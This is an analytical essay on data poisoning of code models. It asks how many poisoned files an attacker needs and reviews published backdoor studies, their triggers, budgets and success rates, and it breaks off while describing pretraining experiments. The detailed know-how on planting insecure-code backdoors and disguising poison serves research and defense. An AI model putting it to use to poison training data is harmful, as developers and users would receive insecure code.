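# How many poisoned files it takes to bias a large code model

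## What is counted, and the two rival answers

Data poisoning means planting material in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Code models, which are language models that complete, write and edit programs, are an obvious target because they learn largely from public repositories, which anyone can create. Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular library, or an insecure method for a routine task, can publish files that use that library or method and wait for a model developer to collect them.

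How worrying this is depends on how many files the attacker needs. The larger code corpora hold hundreds of millions of files, and the newest probably billions. If an attacker must supply a fixed percentage of the files, the attack gets harder as corpora grow, but if a few hundred files are enough at any corpus size, one patient person could do it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that existing work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on a broad corpus) assumed an attacker who controls a percentage of the data. They claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

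It's hard to compare these answers without knowing what "documents", "percentage" and "enough" refer to, and studies differ on all of them.

### From a public repository to a training set

The Stack, a series of open code datasets, is probably the best-documented case. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe its second version in enough detail to follow a file from GitHub to the model. They took the latest revision of the main branch of every GitHub repository in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code. They then identified each file's licence and programming language, dropped files under copyleft or commercial licences, and kept those with a permissive licence or no licence.

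Filters then removed machine-generated files, data files and other low-quality material. Near-deduplication kept one file from each group of files that differ only slightly. The team also redacted personal information, scanned for malware, removed answers to the benchmarks they planned to test on, and deleted code whose owners had opted out. Finally, they regrouped the remaining files by repository, so that each training example is a whole repository with its files in random order.

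BigCode, the collaboration behind the dataset, gives the starting size on its official *the-stack-v2* page as 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories, or 67.5 terabytes. Near-deduplication reduced that to 32.1 terabytes. Lozhkov and colleagues also publish file counts for 32 popular languages, with 784.30 million files after deduplication and 528.44 million in the set that trained the largest StarCoder2 model, which has 15 billion parameters. That set includes nearly all the Python files (56.19 of 56.93 million) but only 62.27 of the 154.28 million Java files, largely because the team cut Java back to 200 gigabytes to keep it in proportion.

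The code in that training set comes to 775.48 billion tokens. A token is a short chunk of text that a model processes as a unit, here about two and a half characters. Pull requests, documentation, Wikipedia and other sources bring the total to 913.23 billion.

The successor, *The Stack v3*, is several times larger. It was released by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It covers 224 million repositories and lists 43.9 billion files, but 28.3 billion of those entries are stubs without content, such as images, oversized files and formats that the language detector did not recognise. The data was crawled directly from GitHub, and the crawl finished on August 7, 2025. Hugging Face derived a training subset of 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories. If its files are the same average size as those in the v2 training set, the subset contains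 roughly four billion files.

Companies other than their makers have also trained on these datasets. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the v3 release, names Nvidia and JetBrains among those that used earlier versions. Developers who build their own corpora seem to follow much the same steps. *UltraData-Code* (2026), a paper on preparing code for training, describes existing corpora as combining language identification, licence and metadata screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-deduplication. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) starts from a GitHub crawl and first removes exact and near duplicates.

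Seed-Coder, ByteDance's family of open code models, also shows that code can enter training in more than one form. Its filtered data includes individual files, whole repositories, commits with the files they touch, and web pages that contain code.

Developers then use the result for pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, code is usually mixed with a lot of other data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that combines public code, deduplicated by file, with synthetic code, web text and mathematics. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, perhaps tens of thousands of files. The same few poisoned files make up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining corpus, which is one reason percentages from the two settings are hard to compare.

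### Poisoned files, triggers and bias

Suppose the makers of PlotFern, a fictional charting library, want code models to recommend it. They publish a few hundred small programs that draw charts with PlotFern. Each program is a poisoned file, meaning a file that someone publishes so that a model trained on it will behave as they want. This purpose makes the file poisoned, even if its code works perfectly well.

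If the model afterwards suggests PlotFern more often to anyone who asks for a bar chart, the attack has produced an untriggered bias. The attack has instead produced a backdoor if the model suggests PlotFern only in programs whose opening comment names the firm Halloway Maps (also invented), and behaves as before everywhere else. The firm's name is the backdoor's trigger.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early study of poisoned code suggestions, uses "trigger" for a whole programming situation, such as any function in a web application that answers a request by rendering a page. Developers routinely write such functions, so the planted behaviour is closer to an untriggered bias than to a backdoor in the strict sense. A separate experiment in the paper narrowed the trigger to a string that would appear only in one victim's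 files, which clearly makes the planted behaviour a backdoor.

The distinction may well affect the number of poisoned files needed, because Halloway Maps appears in nobody else's code, while a general preference for PlotFern has to compete with every other charting program in the corpus.

### Files, tokens and exposures

Researchers state the attacker's budget in several units. The table converts a budget of 160 poisoned files, the number that Aghakhani and colleagues used, into each of them. The conversion assumes eight files per repository, which is an invented figure, and 1,500 tokens per file, which is roughly the average in the StarCoder2 training set. That average is slightly too high because the token total covers 619 languages and the file count covers only 32.

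| Unit | Conversion | Result for 160 files |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | files ÷ poisoned files per repository | 20, at 8 files each |
| Tokens | files × average length | 240,000, at 1,500 tokens each |
| Poisoning rate by files | poisoned files ÷ all files | 0.2% of 80,000 files; 0.00003% of 528 million |
| Poisoning rate by tokens | poisoned tokens ÷ all tokens | 0.00003% of 775 billion tokens |
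| Exposures | files × passes over the data | 480, at three passes |

The table omits "document" because its size depends on how the developer divides the corpus. If each file is a separate training example, the 160 files are 160 documents. In StarCoder2's training data, where each repository is a single example, they would be 20 documents.

The two rates agree in the table only because the poisoned files are of average length. If they were 300 tokens long, the rate by files would not change, but the rate by tokens would drop to a fifth. The rate by tokens also depends on which training data is counted. The same 240,000 poisoned tokens are about 30 per hundred million tokens of StarCoder2's code, 5 per hundred million of the Stack v3 training subset, and 2 per hundred million of Mellum2's whole pretraining mix.

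An exposure is one pass of the model over one poisoned file. Exposures are the least visible unit because the attacker never sees how many passes the developer chooses. Lozhkov and colleagues allowed up to five passes over their data, so 160 poisoned files could produce up to 800 exposures. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes three passes over curated real code in the main phase of pretraining and one more in the final phase, which would produce 640 exposures from the same number of files. Repeating the whole corpus evenly multiplies the exposures but leaves the poisoning rate unchanged. Repeating some parts more than others, as that project did when it gave real code three passes and synthetic code two, raises the effective rate of any poison in the parts repeated more.

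The same project also trained on synthetic material derived from real code: reviews, question-and-answer pairs, rewrites, explanatory dialogues and translations into other programming languages. A rewrite of a PlotFern program presumably still uses PlotFern, so one poisoned file could lead to several documents that the attacker never wrote, an effect that none of the units above measures.

A file count also doesn't show how varied the files are. Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 files, made up of sixteen copies of each of ten base files. One could fairly report this as 10 base files, 160 files, or 480 exposures after three passes.

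All these figures refer to poisoned files that reach the training data. An attacker may have to publish more, because filters and deduplication remove some.

### What counts as success

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so researchers usually draw several samples for each test prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts, or in some studies the share of samples, on which the planted behaviour appears. Aghakhani and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt and reported "attack@k", the share of prompts for which at least one of the first *k* samples showed the behaviour.

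One hit in ten is much easier to get than a hit on the first try. If each sample independently has a probability *p* of showing the planted behaviour, the chance of at least one hit in *k* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that gives the planted answer 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving it at least once in ten samples and an 81% chance in 32. The same model can therefore score 5%, 40% or 81%, depending on whether the test draws one, ten or 32 samples.

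This directly affects how many files an attack seems to need. The first two columns of the next table contain invented values, and the other columns are calculated with the formula.

| Poisoned files | Hit in a single sample | At least one hit in 10 | At least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 40% | 81% |
| 200 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 400 | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
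| 800 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an attack "works" when its success rate reaches 50%. The smallest budget in the table that works is then 800 files if the researcher looks at single samples, 200 if one hit in ten samples is enough, and 100 if one hit in 32 is enough. With a 25% threshold, the smallest budgets are 800, 100 and 25 files. The same invented attack therefore takes from 25 to 800 files, depending on how success is defined.

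Real results probably spread less than this. For the simplest of their attacks, Aghakhani and colleagues report an average of 41.88% with ten samples and 56.88% with 50. If every prompt had the same chance per sample, the first figure would imply a *p* of about 5%, which would put the rate at 50 samples above 90%. The hits must have clustered, with some prompts producing the planted answer often and others hardly ever, however many samples the researchers drew. This is partly because the figures average over four planted behaviours, one of which was much harder to plant than the rest.

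The meaning of an ASR also depends on how often the clean model produces the target code. Before any poisoning, the model in that study did so within ten samples on 12.5% of prompts in one trial and 2.5% in another. An ASR of 15% would mean very little in the first trial and rather more in the second. The comparison is essential for an untriggered bias, since an unpoisoned model may sometimes recommend PlotFern. The sensible measure there is the increase in how often the model recommends it, for example from 2% of chart requests to 12%.

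Smaller choices in the testing also affect the result. Aghakhani and colleagues tested 40 prompts per trial, so one prompt shifts the rate by 2.5 percentage points. They also kept the best score from three settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Taking the best score is standard practice for code benchmarks, but it favours the attack.

It isn't obvious which measure is right. For a developer who accepts the first suggestion, the single-sample rate is the chance of getting a bad one. An attacker who wants only a few victims among thousands of users could accept a low single-sample rate, because someone will still get the bad suggestion. If two studies used different measures, the difference between their counts can't simply be attributed to the models.

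### Three ways the count could grow

Once the measure and its threshold are fixed, the disagreement is about how *N*, the number of poisoned files an attack needs, relates to *D*, the number of files in the training corpus.

- **Fixed share:** *N* = *rD*, where *r* is a constant poisoning rate. Doubling the corpus doubles the files the attacker needs.
- **Fixed count:** *N* = *c*, where *c* is a constant. The size of the corpus drops out.
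- **Slow growth:** *N* is proportional to *D*^*α*, with *α* between 0 and 1. The count rises with the corpus, but the share it represents falls.

The share of poisoned files should matter if a model's suggestions roughly reflect the mix of code it was trained on, because more clean code then dilutes the poison. The number of exposures should matter instead if the planted behaviour depends on something that never appears in clean code, such as the name Halloway Maps, because another million clean files would do little to weaken it. Slow growth would fit a model that partly forgets, since the same exposures lie further apart in a larger corpus.

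A single formula covers all three cases. If an attack needs *N*₁ files in a corpus of size *D*₁, then in a corpus of size *D*₂ it needs

*N*₂ = *N*₁ × (*D*₂ / *D*₁)^*α*,

with *α* = 1 for a fixed share and *α* = 0 for a fixed count. Take the 160 files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000, which is 0.2% by files, and suppose for the sake of argument that 160 is exactly what the attack needs there. An illustrative corpus of 100 million files is 1,250 times larger. A fixed share then requires 200,000 poisoned files. Square-root growth (*α* = 0.5) multiplies the budget by the square root of 1,250, about 35, and gives roughly 5,700. A fixed count leaves it at 160.

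| Hypothesis | 80,000 files | 160,000 files | 100 million files | 528 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share (*α* = 1) | 160 | 320 | 200,000 | 1.06 million |
| Square-root growth (*α* = 0.5) | 160 | 226 | about 5,700 | about 13,000 |
| Very slow growth (*α* = 0.1) | 160 | about 170 | about 330 | about 390 |
| Fixed count (*α* = 0) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

The last column is the size of the StarCoder2 training set in its 32 main languages. At that size, the larger answer is more than six thousand times the smaller, which is roughly the difference between the number of files one person could produce as a side project and a number large enough to be noticed.

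The hypotheses give the same number in the first column, so an experiment at one corpus size fits them all equally well. Whether a study reports "0.2% of the data" or "160 files" doesn't show whether the share or the count matters. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to vary the corpus size. They can keep the number of poisoned files fixed while adding clean data and see whether the attack's success rate falls, or they can search for the smallest number of poisoned files that works at each size. Only doubling the corpus doesn't help much, since 160, 226 and 320 files could easily produce similar scores on a few dozen test prompts.

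At the other end of the table, it would be very hard to establish whether the count is constant or grows with an exponent of 0.1. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who needs 160 files in the first case and fewer than 400 in the second. The main question is whether *α* is close to 0 or is near a half or above.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, about a 43-fold range. Under a fixed share, the required number of poisoned documents would have risen 43-fold across that range, and under square-root growth it would have risen six- to sevenfold. They found a nearly constant count instead. The datasets were "Chinchilla-optimal", meaning about 20 training tokens per parameter, so larger models also had larger corpora, and the effect of model size could in principle mask the effect of corpus size,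 or the reverse. The largest corpus is also only about a nineteenth the size of the Stack v3 training subset and a fortieth the size of Mellum2's pretraining mix, so estimating a count for models trained on datasets that large involves some extrapolation.

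## Counts reported for code models

Published attacks on code models have used from 20 poisoned samples to many thousands of files. Researchers chose nearly all of these numbers before training. When an attack worked, the number of files was enough for that model and dataset, but half as many might also have worked, and a larger corpus might have required more. Of these studies, Aghakhani and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of corpus size, by doubling and then tripling the clean data while keeping the same 160 poisoned files.

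All of these experiments planted insecure coding choices. Aghakhani and colleagues mention the PlotFern kind of attack, in which a cloud company steers programmers towards its own libraries, but they did not test it.

### Thousands of files in 2,800 repositories

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked two systems that suggest code as a programmer types. One was GPT-2, an early language model with a little over 100 million parameters, which they trained on code. The other was Pythia, which Microsoft offered in its Visual Studio editor and which suggests only attributes, such as the function or constant that follows a module's name. It is unrelated to the later Pythia language models.

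GPT-2 and Pythia were both trained on 2,800 of the most popular Python repositories on GitHub, GPT-2 for one pass and Pythia for 30. The team seems to have trained GPT-2 almost from scratch, reusing only the token embeddings from the English-language model. If so, the poison was present throughout training, as it would be in pretraining, although the corpus was tiny by current standards.

The researchers planted three "baits": an insecure encryption mode, an obsolete version of a security protocol, and too few iterations when a program derives a key from a password. They made 800 files containing each bait. For the encryption mode and the protocol version, they added 800 files that used the same module in other ways, to keep the model accurate on the rest of the module. They also tried targeted attacks, in which the bait should appear only in files from one repository. These needed another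 800 files with the secure choice. A poisoning set therefore held between 800 and 2,400 files, all made from the same 800 originals. The targeted attacks on GPT-2 used 3,000 files with the bait and 3,000 with the secure choice.

Each of these counts is for one bait, but the team combined the sets before training. By their recipe, the single GPT-2 model that received all three untargeted attacks had about 4,000 poisoned files in its corpus. Each GPT-2 model in the targeted experiment received sets for three repositories, about 18,000 files in total.

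Schuster and colleagues give the size of the corpus in repositories, so the share of poisoned files has to be estimated. In their test data, repositories with more than ten files averaged 94 files each. If the training repositories were similar, the corpus held at most about 260,000 files. The 800 files with one bait would then make up at least 0.3% of the corpus, the pooled 4,000 at least 1.5%, and the 18,000 in the targeted experiment more than 6%.

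To test the untargeted attacks, the researchers inserted a line that calls for one of the three choices into 1,500 unseen files and recorded how often the bait was the model's first suggestion. For GPT-2, this rate rose from 0% to 100% for the encryption mode, from 2.2% to 90.5% for the protocol version and from 0.6% to 77.4% for the number of iterations. For Pythia, it rose from 0% to 39.5% for the protocol version and stayed at 0% for the encryption mode. Pythia had 24,000 exposures to files with the encryption-mode bait over 30 passes, compared with 800 for GPT-2, so the difference between the two models mattered far more here than the number of exposures.

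A suggestion can rank first without having a high probability. GPT-2 ranked the low iteration count first in 77.4% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 24.5%. A programmer who accepts the top suggestion would usually get the bait, while a tool that samples completions at random would produce it about a quarter of the time. For the encryption mode and the protocol version, the researchers removed suggestions that static analysis ruled out, so the bait was ranked against fairly few alternatives.

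The targeted attacks were less successful on GPT-2 despite the extra files. The bait ranked first in 38% to 50% of cases in the targeted repositories and in 22% to 25% elsewhere, where it should not have appeared. On Pythia, the protocol bait was much better confined to the targeted repositories, ranking first in 96.7% of cases there and 11.7% elsewhere.

### 160 files in 80,000

Later researchers mostly started from a model that could already write code. Aghakhani and colleagues used a version of CodeGen, Salesforce's family of open models, that was pretrained on English text and six programming languages. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter model for up to three passes over 80,000 Python files, 160 of which were poisoned.

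The table gives attack@10, averaged over four security weaknesses, for three ways of writing the poison. Simple follows Schuster and colleagues and shows the insecure code openly. Covert puts the same code in a part of the file that doesn't run. TrojanPuzzle leaves out a piece of the insecure code, so the model has to learn a pattern that lets it fill the gap.

| Run | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
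|---|---|---|---|
| 350M model, 80,000 files, mean of three passes | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| The same, after the third pass | 36.88% | 36.25% | 16.88% |
| 350M model, 160,000 files, mean of three passes | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| 2.7B model, 80,000 files, mean of three passes | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |
| The same, after the third pass | 28.75% | 28.13% | 15.00% |

With the same number of files, TrojanPuzzle succeeded about half as often as the other two methods. The gap was smaller with 50 samples per prompt, where TrojanPuzzle reached 38.54% and Simple reached 56.88%. So the number of poisoned files needed also depends on how directly the files show the model what to produce.

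The third pass did not help the attack. To see whether this was a fluke, Aghakhani and colleagues continued one trial to ten passes. It tested path traversal, a weakness that lets outsiders read files they shouldn't. The success rates of Simple, Covert and TrojanPuzzle fell from 72.5%, 77.5% and 52.5% after two passes (320 exposures) to 45%, 50% and 17.5% after ten (1,600 exposures). The clean files were repeated just as often, which may be why the extra exposures didn't strengthen the planted behaviour, but the drop surprised the team and they don't explain it.

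The same amount of poison also had very different effects across the four weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, was the hardest to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues think this is because the insecure code in that trial was so unusual. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, while the target code for the two most successful trials occurred 504 and 87 times. If they are right, it takes less poison to make a model favour code it has already seen than code that is nearly new to it.

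Competition from clean code could also be part of the explanation. In one part of their collection, the researchers found 1,345 files that handled the cross-site-scripting task securely and 88 that handled path traversal securely. They drew the clean fine-tuning files from another part of about the same size. If the two parts were alike, the 80,000-file training set contained roughly 450 clean files for cross-site scripting and 30 for path traversal, compared with 160 poisoned files in each trial. Competition can't fully explain the result, though, because the other highly successful trial had around 300 clean files for its task.

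To test a trigger string specific to one victim, Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the path-traversal trial with the string in every poisoned file and the unaltered originals added to the training data. After the first pass, the average success rate of the three methods was 80.83% with 50 samples per prompt. After the third pass, their individual rates were 75%, 70% and 45%, compared with 80%, 80% and 77.5% without the string. There is no sign here that the string made the attack easier, even though clean code never contains it. However, the comparison is not very sensitive, because the ordinary attack already succeeded on most prompts. All the prompts in this test contained the string, so the results don't show how often the insecure code also appeared without it.

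A further experiment used only ten poisoned files, in models that had already learned the behaviour from 160. The researchers tried to repair the models by removing the neurons that clean code activated least and then fine-tuning on 10,000 files. When all of these files were clean, three passes reduced the success rate of Simple from 80% to 70%, and of TrojanPuzzle from 55% to 37.5%. Poisoning ten of the files was enough to keep the rates at 80% and 55% after three passes, but after ten passes they had fallen to 65% and 25%.

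### Doubling and tripling the clean data

The run with 160,000 files is the most relevant to the dispute over whether poisoning takes a fixed share or a fixed number of files. Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the total, which halved the poisoning rate to 0.1%. There was then about one poisoned file in every ten batches of training data, down from one in every five. The average success rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for Simple, 6.5 for Covert and 0.4 for TrojanPuzzle.

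The researchers then repeated the path traversal test alone with 240,000 files, a poisoning rate of 0.067%. The highest attack success rates over the three passes were 77.5%, 80% and 55%, compared with 80%, 80% and 55% with 80,000 files. They conclude that the size of the set made no significant difference, and suggest that large models memorise rare examples that occur anywhere in the training data.

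The results are evidence against a strict dependence on the share, but weaker evidence than this conclusion implies. The drops of about six points for Simple and Covert could be a mild dilution effect or just noise. Each average rests on 160 prompts, 40 per weakness. If the prompts are treated as independent, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about four points, and variation between training runs probably adds to this. The paper reports the success rate of Simple after two passes in the path-traversal trial as 72.5% in one place and 80% in another, presumably from two runs with the same 160 files.

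Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 poisoned files at all three dataset sizes, so we can't tell how close that number was to the minimum at any of them. The success rate could stay flat even if the number of files needed grew with the dataset. Suppose 50 poisoned files were enough for the full effect in a set of 80,000. If the required share were fixed, a set of 240,000 would need 150, and 160 would still be enough.

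The added clean data was also mostly unrelated to the task. By the estimate above, even the set of 240,000 contained only about 90 clean files that dealt with the path-traversal task, so the 160 poisoned files still outnumbered them. The experiment therefore tests whether unrelated code dilutes the poison, and such code seems to do so only slightly, if at all.

Changing the model had about the same effect as doubling the data. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, nearly eight times the size of the first, had average success rates two to seven points lower. It may have learned faster, at least from the indirect poison, since TrojanPuzzle reached 26.88% on it after a single pass and 18.13% on the smaller model. The larger model did not need noticeably more or fewer poisoned files, but testing two sizes with one poisoning budget can't show much more than that.

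### The same budget with an explicit trigger

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied much of this design for their CodeBreaker attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. They again fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 Python files with 160 poisoned ones. This time, the 160 consisted of seven insecure copies of each of 20 base files, plus the 20 unaltered originals. Only 140 files therefore contained the insecure code. The other 20 still count as poisoned here because the attacker supplies them to teach the model when to behave normally.

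Their measurements are more informative than most. They tested 40 prompts with the trigger and the same 40 without it, drew ten samples for each, and counted both the prompts that produced insecure code at least once and the samples that contained it. In the main case, they planted a cross-site-scripting weakness with a comment line as the trigger. After one pass, the most lightly disguised version of the insecure code appeared at least once for 25 of the 40 prompts (62.5%) and in 178 of the 400 samples (44.5%). The insecure samples clustered on certain prompts, as they had for Aghakhani and colleagues. Drawing more samples would not have produced many more insecure completions for the other prompts, and perhaps adding more copies of the same 20 base files wouldn't have either.

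The choice of trigger strongly affected how often the model produced the insecure code when the trigger was absent. With the comment line as the trigger, the model did so for one of the 40 prompts without it after the first pass, and for none after that. When Yan and colleagues used an unrelated import statement instead, the model did so for 13 of the 40 after the first pass and seven after the third. The same 160 files thus produced a fairly pure backdoor with the comment line and something closer to a general bias with the import statement.

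The length of the planted code mattered too. The most heavily rewritten version appeared in 118 of 400 samples after the first pass. This version was longer, and the 128-token limit on answers sometimes cut it off. A short preference, such as the name of a library, should be easier to reproduce in full.

The rate of 0.2% understates how prominent the poison was on this task. Yan and colleagues drew their clean files from a part of their data containing 432,243 files, of which 536 used the secure method and ten used the insecure one. A random draw of 80,000 would include about 100 secure files and two insecure ones. The 140 insecure files would then have outnumbered the secure ones.

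### Very small and very large budgets

*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo et al., 2023) reports the smallest count in this literature. With 20 poisoned samples, 2.9% of the fine-tuning set, models produced vulnerable code in up to about 41% of cases. The whole set can't have been much larger than 690 samples. Each sample was a short description paired with code, so 20 of them contain much less text than 20 ordinary source files.

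Unlike most of the other studies, Cotroneo and colleagues increased the amount of poison in steps, and they found that the attack's success depended strongly on the poisoning rate and the type of model. But they kept the training set the same size, so the number of poisoned files rose with the rate, and their results can't separate the effects of the two.

At the other extreme, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, studied an attacker who fine-tunes an open model to write vulnerable code and publishes it as a helpful coding model. This is usually called model poisoning, and it doesn't require getting anything into someone else's training data. The poison count is the number of training examples the attacker prepares, which could be very large without anyone noticing, since no developer has to collect them from public repositories.

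Tran and colleagues used the formatting of the user's code as the trigger. They first trained the model on over 100,000 real files in five common Python styles so that it would learn to tell the styles apart. They then fine-tuned it on a separate dataset of 13,638 to 32,706 examples for each of five weaknesses. About half of the examples were poisoned, or roughly 6,800 to 16,400 per weakness.

The main model tested was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, checked one output per prompt for vulnerabilities. On test prompts similar to the training examples, the model wrote vulnerable code in 67.2% to 94.9% of cases with the trigger and 3.2% to 25.3% without it. The rates without the trigger were not far from the original model's.

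The rates were mostly lower on real code. For improper input validation, the weakness with the 94.9% rate, the trigger produced vulnerable code in 90.9% of cases on real files involving a relevant task and in 46.8% on a random selection of real files. For SQL injection, the corresponding figures were 67.2%, 35.3% and 1.0%. The SQL injection dataset was also the smallest of the five, but the results don't show that its size lowered the rate, because each dataset concerned a different weakness. The paper attributes the low rate to the model's safety training.

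The strength of the fine-tuning affected the success rate even when the data stayed the same. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, adding more of these parameters raised the success rate for path traversal on real files from 53.5% to 64.3%.

In a preliminary experiment, Tran and colleagues mixed the poisoned dataset for a weakness with the 100,000 or more benign files and trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on everything together. The attack had no effect, which they attribute to the imbalance between poisoned and benign examples. But judging by the dataset sizes, poisoned examples would still have made up roughly 8% to 12% of the mixture, at least 40 times the rate at which 160 files affected CodeGen. The mixed model's results were also within a percentage point of the original model's on every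 test and identical on most, which is surprising after training on more than 100,000 files, whether or not the backdoor took hold. The fine-tuning may have been too weak to change the model at all, so it would be rash to conclude from this experiment that attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data.

Tran and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on vulnerable files found by scanning six million real scripts. This raised the share of vulnerable output from 3.4% to 38.2% for improper input validation, but only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. They attribute the weak results to the files' small number, low quality and varied purposes. Files written for the attack would probably have a much larger effect than the same number of naturally occurring ones.

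Schuster and colleagues compared the two routes more directly, using the same kind of untargeted sets for both. When they fine-tuned the finished GPT-2 model on the poisoned files alone, for five passes, its average probability for the three baits rose to between 91.5% and 100%. When they mixed the files into the training corpus, it was between 24.5% and 88.2%. Results from model poisoning therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many files an attacker would have to publish.

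### The counts side by side

For Schuster and colleagues, the table gives the untargeted results unless it states otherwise. For Aghakhani and colleagues, it gives the results of the Simple method. Poisoning rates are the share of files poisoned, or of samples where the dataset consists of short examples.

| Study | Model | Training set | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
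| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, over 100M | 2,800 repositories | 800 to 1,600 per bait, about 4,000 in all | at least 1.5% (estimate) | first suggestion | 77.4% to 100% |
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, targeted attack | 2,800 repositories | 6,000 per target, about 18,000 in all | over 6% (estimate) | first suggestion in targeted files | 37.7% to 49.5% |
| Schuster and colleagues | Pythia | 2,800 repositories | 1,600 per bait | at least 1% in all (estimate) | first suggestion | 0% and 39.5% |
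| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350M | 80,000 files | 160 | 0.2% | one hit in 10 samples | 41.88% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350M | 160,000 files | 160 | 0.1% | one hit in 10 samples | 36.25% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 350M | 240,000 files | 160 | 0.067% | one hit in 10 samples, best pass, path traversal only | 77.5% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen, 2.7B | 80,000 files | 160 | 0.2% | one hit in 10 samples | 35.42% |
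| Yan and colleagues | CodeGen, 350M | 80,000 files | 160, of which 140 insecure | 0.2% | one hit in 10 samples, first pass, comment trigger | 62.5% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | several code generators | about 690 samples | 20 | 2.9% | share of vulnerable output | up to about 41% |
| Tran and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 13,638 to 32,706 samples | about 6,800 to 16,400 | about 50% | single output with trigger | 67.2% to 94.9% |

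The right comparison for the 77.5% with 240,000 files is the 80% for the same trial with 80,000 files. The 77.5% looks like an improvement on the rows around it only because it comes from one of the easier trials and from the best pass.

The counts are best read as upper limits on the number of files needed. Where 160 files produced a given success rate, fewer might have produced it in the same setting. Combining the most alarming figures from different rows would be misleading. The 20 samples worked in a set of under a thousand, and the poisoning rate of 0.067% came with 160 files, so neither result shows that 20 files would work among 240,000.

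Aghakhani et al. and Yan et al. both copied a small set of base files to allow a fair comparison with TrojanPuzzle, which needs several versions of each file. Aghakhani et al. think a real attacker might do better with more base files, so their count of 160 files could overstate how many an attack needs. But a developer who removes duplicates would leave only a fraction of these files.

The numbers are also hard to apply to large models because of the stage at which the poison was added. All of these researchers except Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, so the poison was added near the end of training. A model poisoned in pretraining would usually be trained further afterwards, which probably makes the attack harder. But fine-tuning typically makes only small adjustments, which have to override what the model has already learned, so for some behaviours poisoning could conceivably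 be harder in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

The corpus sizes also vary only threefold, which is far too little to establish how the count grows with corpus size. If the count grew with the square root of corpus size, an attack that needed exactly 160 files among 80,000 would need 277 among 240,000, and a few dozen test prompts could easily miss the effect of still using only 160. The near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for language models is stronger evidence about growth, because they varied the corpus far more.

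## Whether the count grows with the corpus

Souly and colleagues tested, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, how the count changes with the amount of clean data. They trained their models on general text rather than code, and the behaviours they planted have little to do with programming. Two later papers report similar tests in fine-tuning.

### The 72 pretrained models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At each size they used the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the optimal amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for 72 models in all.

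The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens, and the team scattered these documents at random through the training data. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests until the model had learned to refuse them, which happens in post-training.

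To measure success, the team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to guess as one drawn from 50 equally likely options. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

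With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, every model ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, about as much as 280 average files in StarCoder2's training set. The table shows this total as a share of each corpus. The last column shows how many poisoned documents would have been needed if the required share were constant and 250 were exactly enough for the smallest model on its optimal corpus.

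| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed under a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half corpus | 6 billion | 0.007% | 125 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 600M, double corpus | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 500 |
| 2B, half corpus | 20 billion | 0.0021% | about 420 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 2B, double corpus | 80 billion | 0.0005% | about 1,670 |
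| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,920 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,420 |
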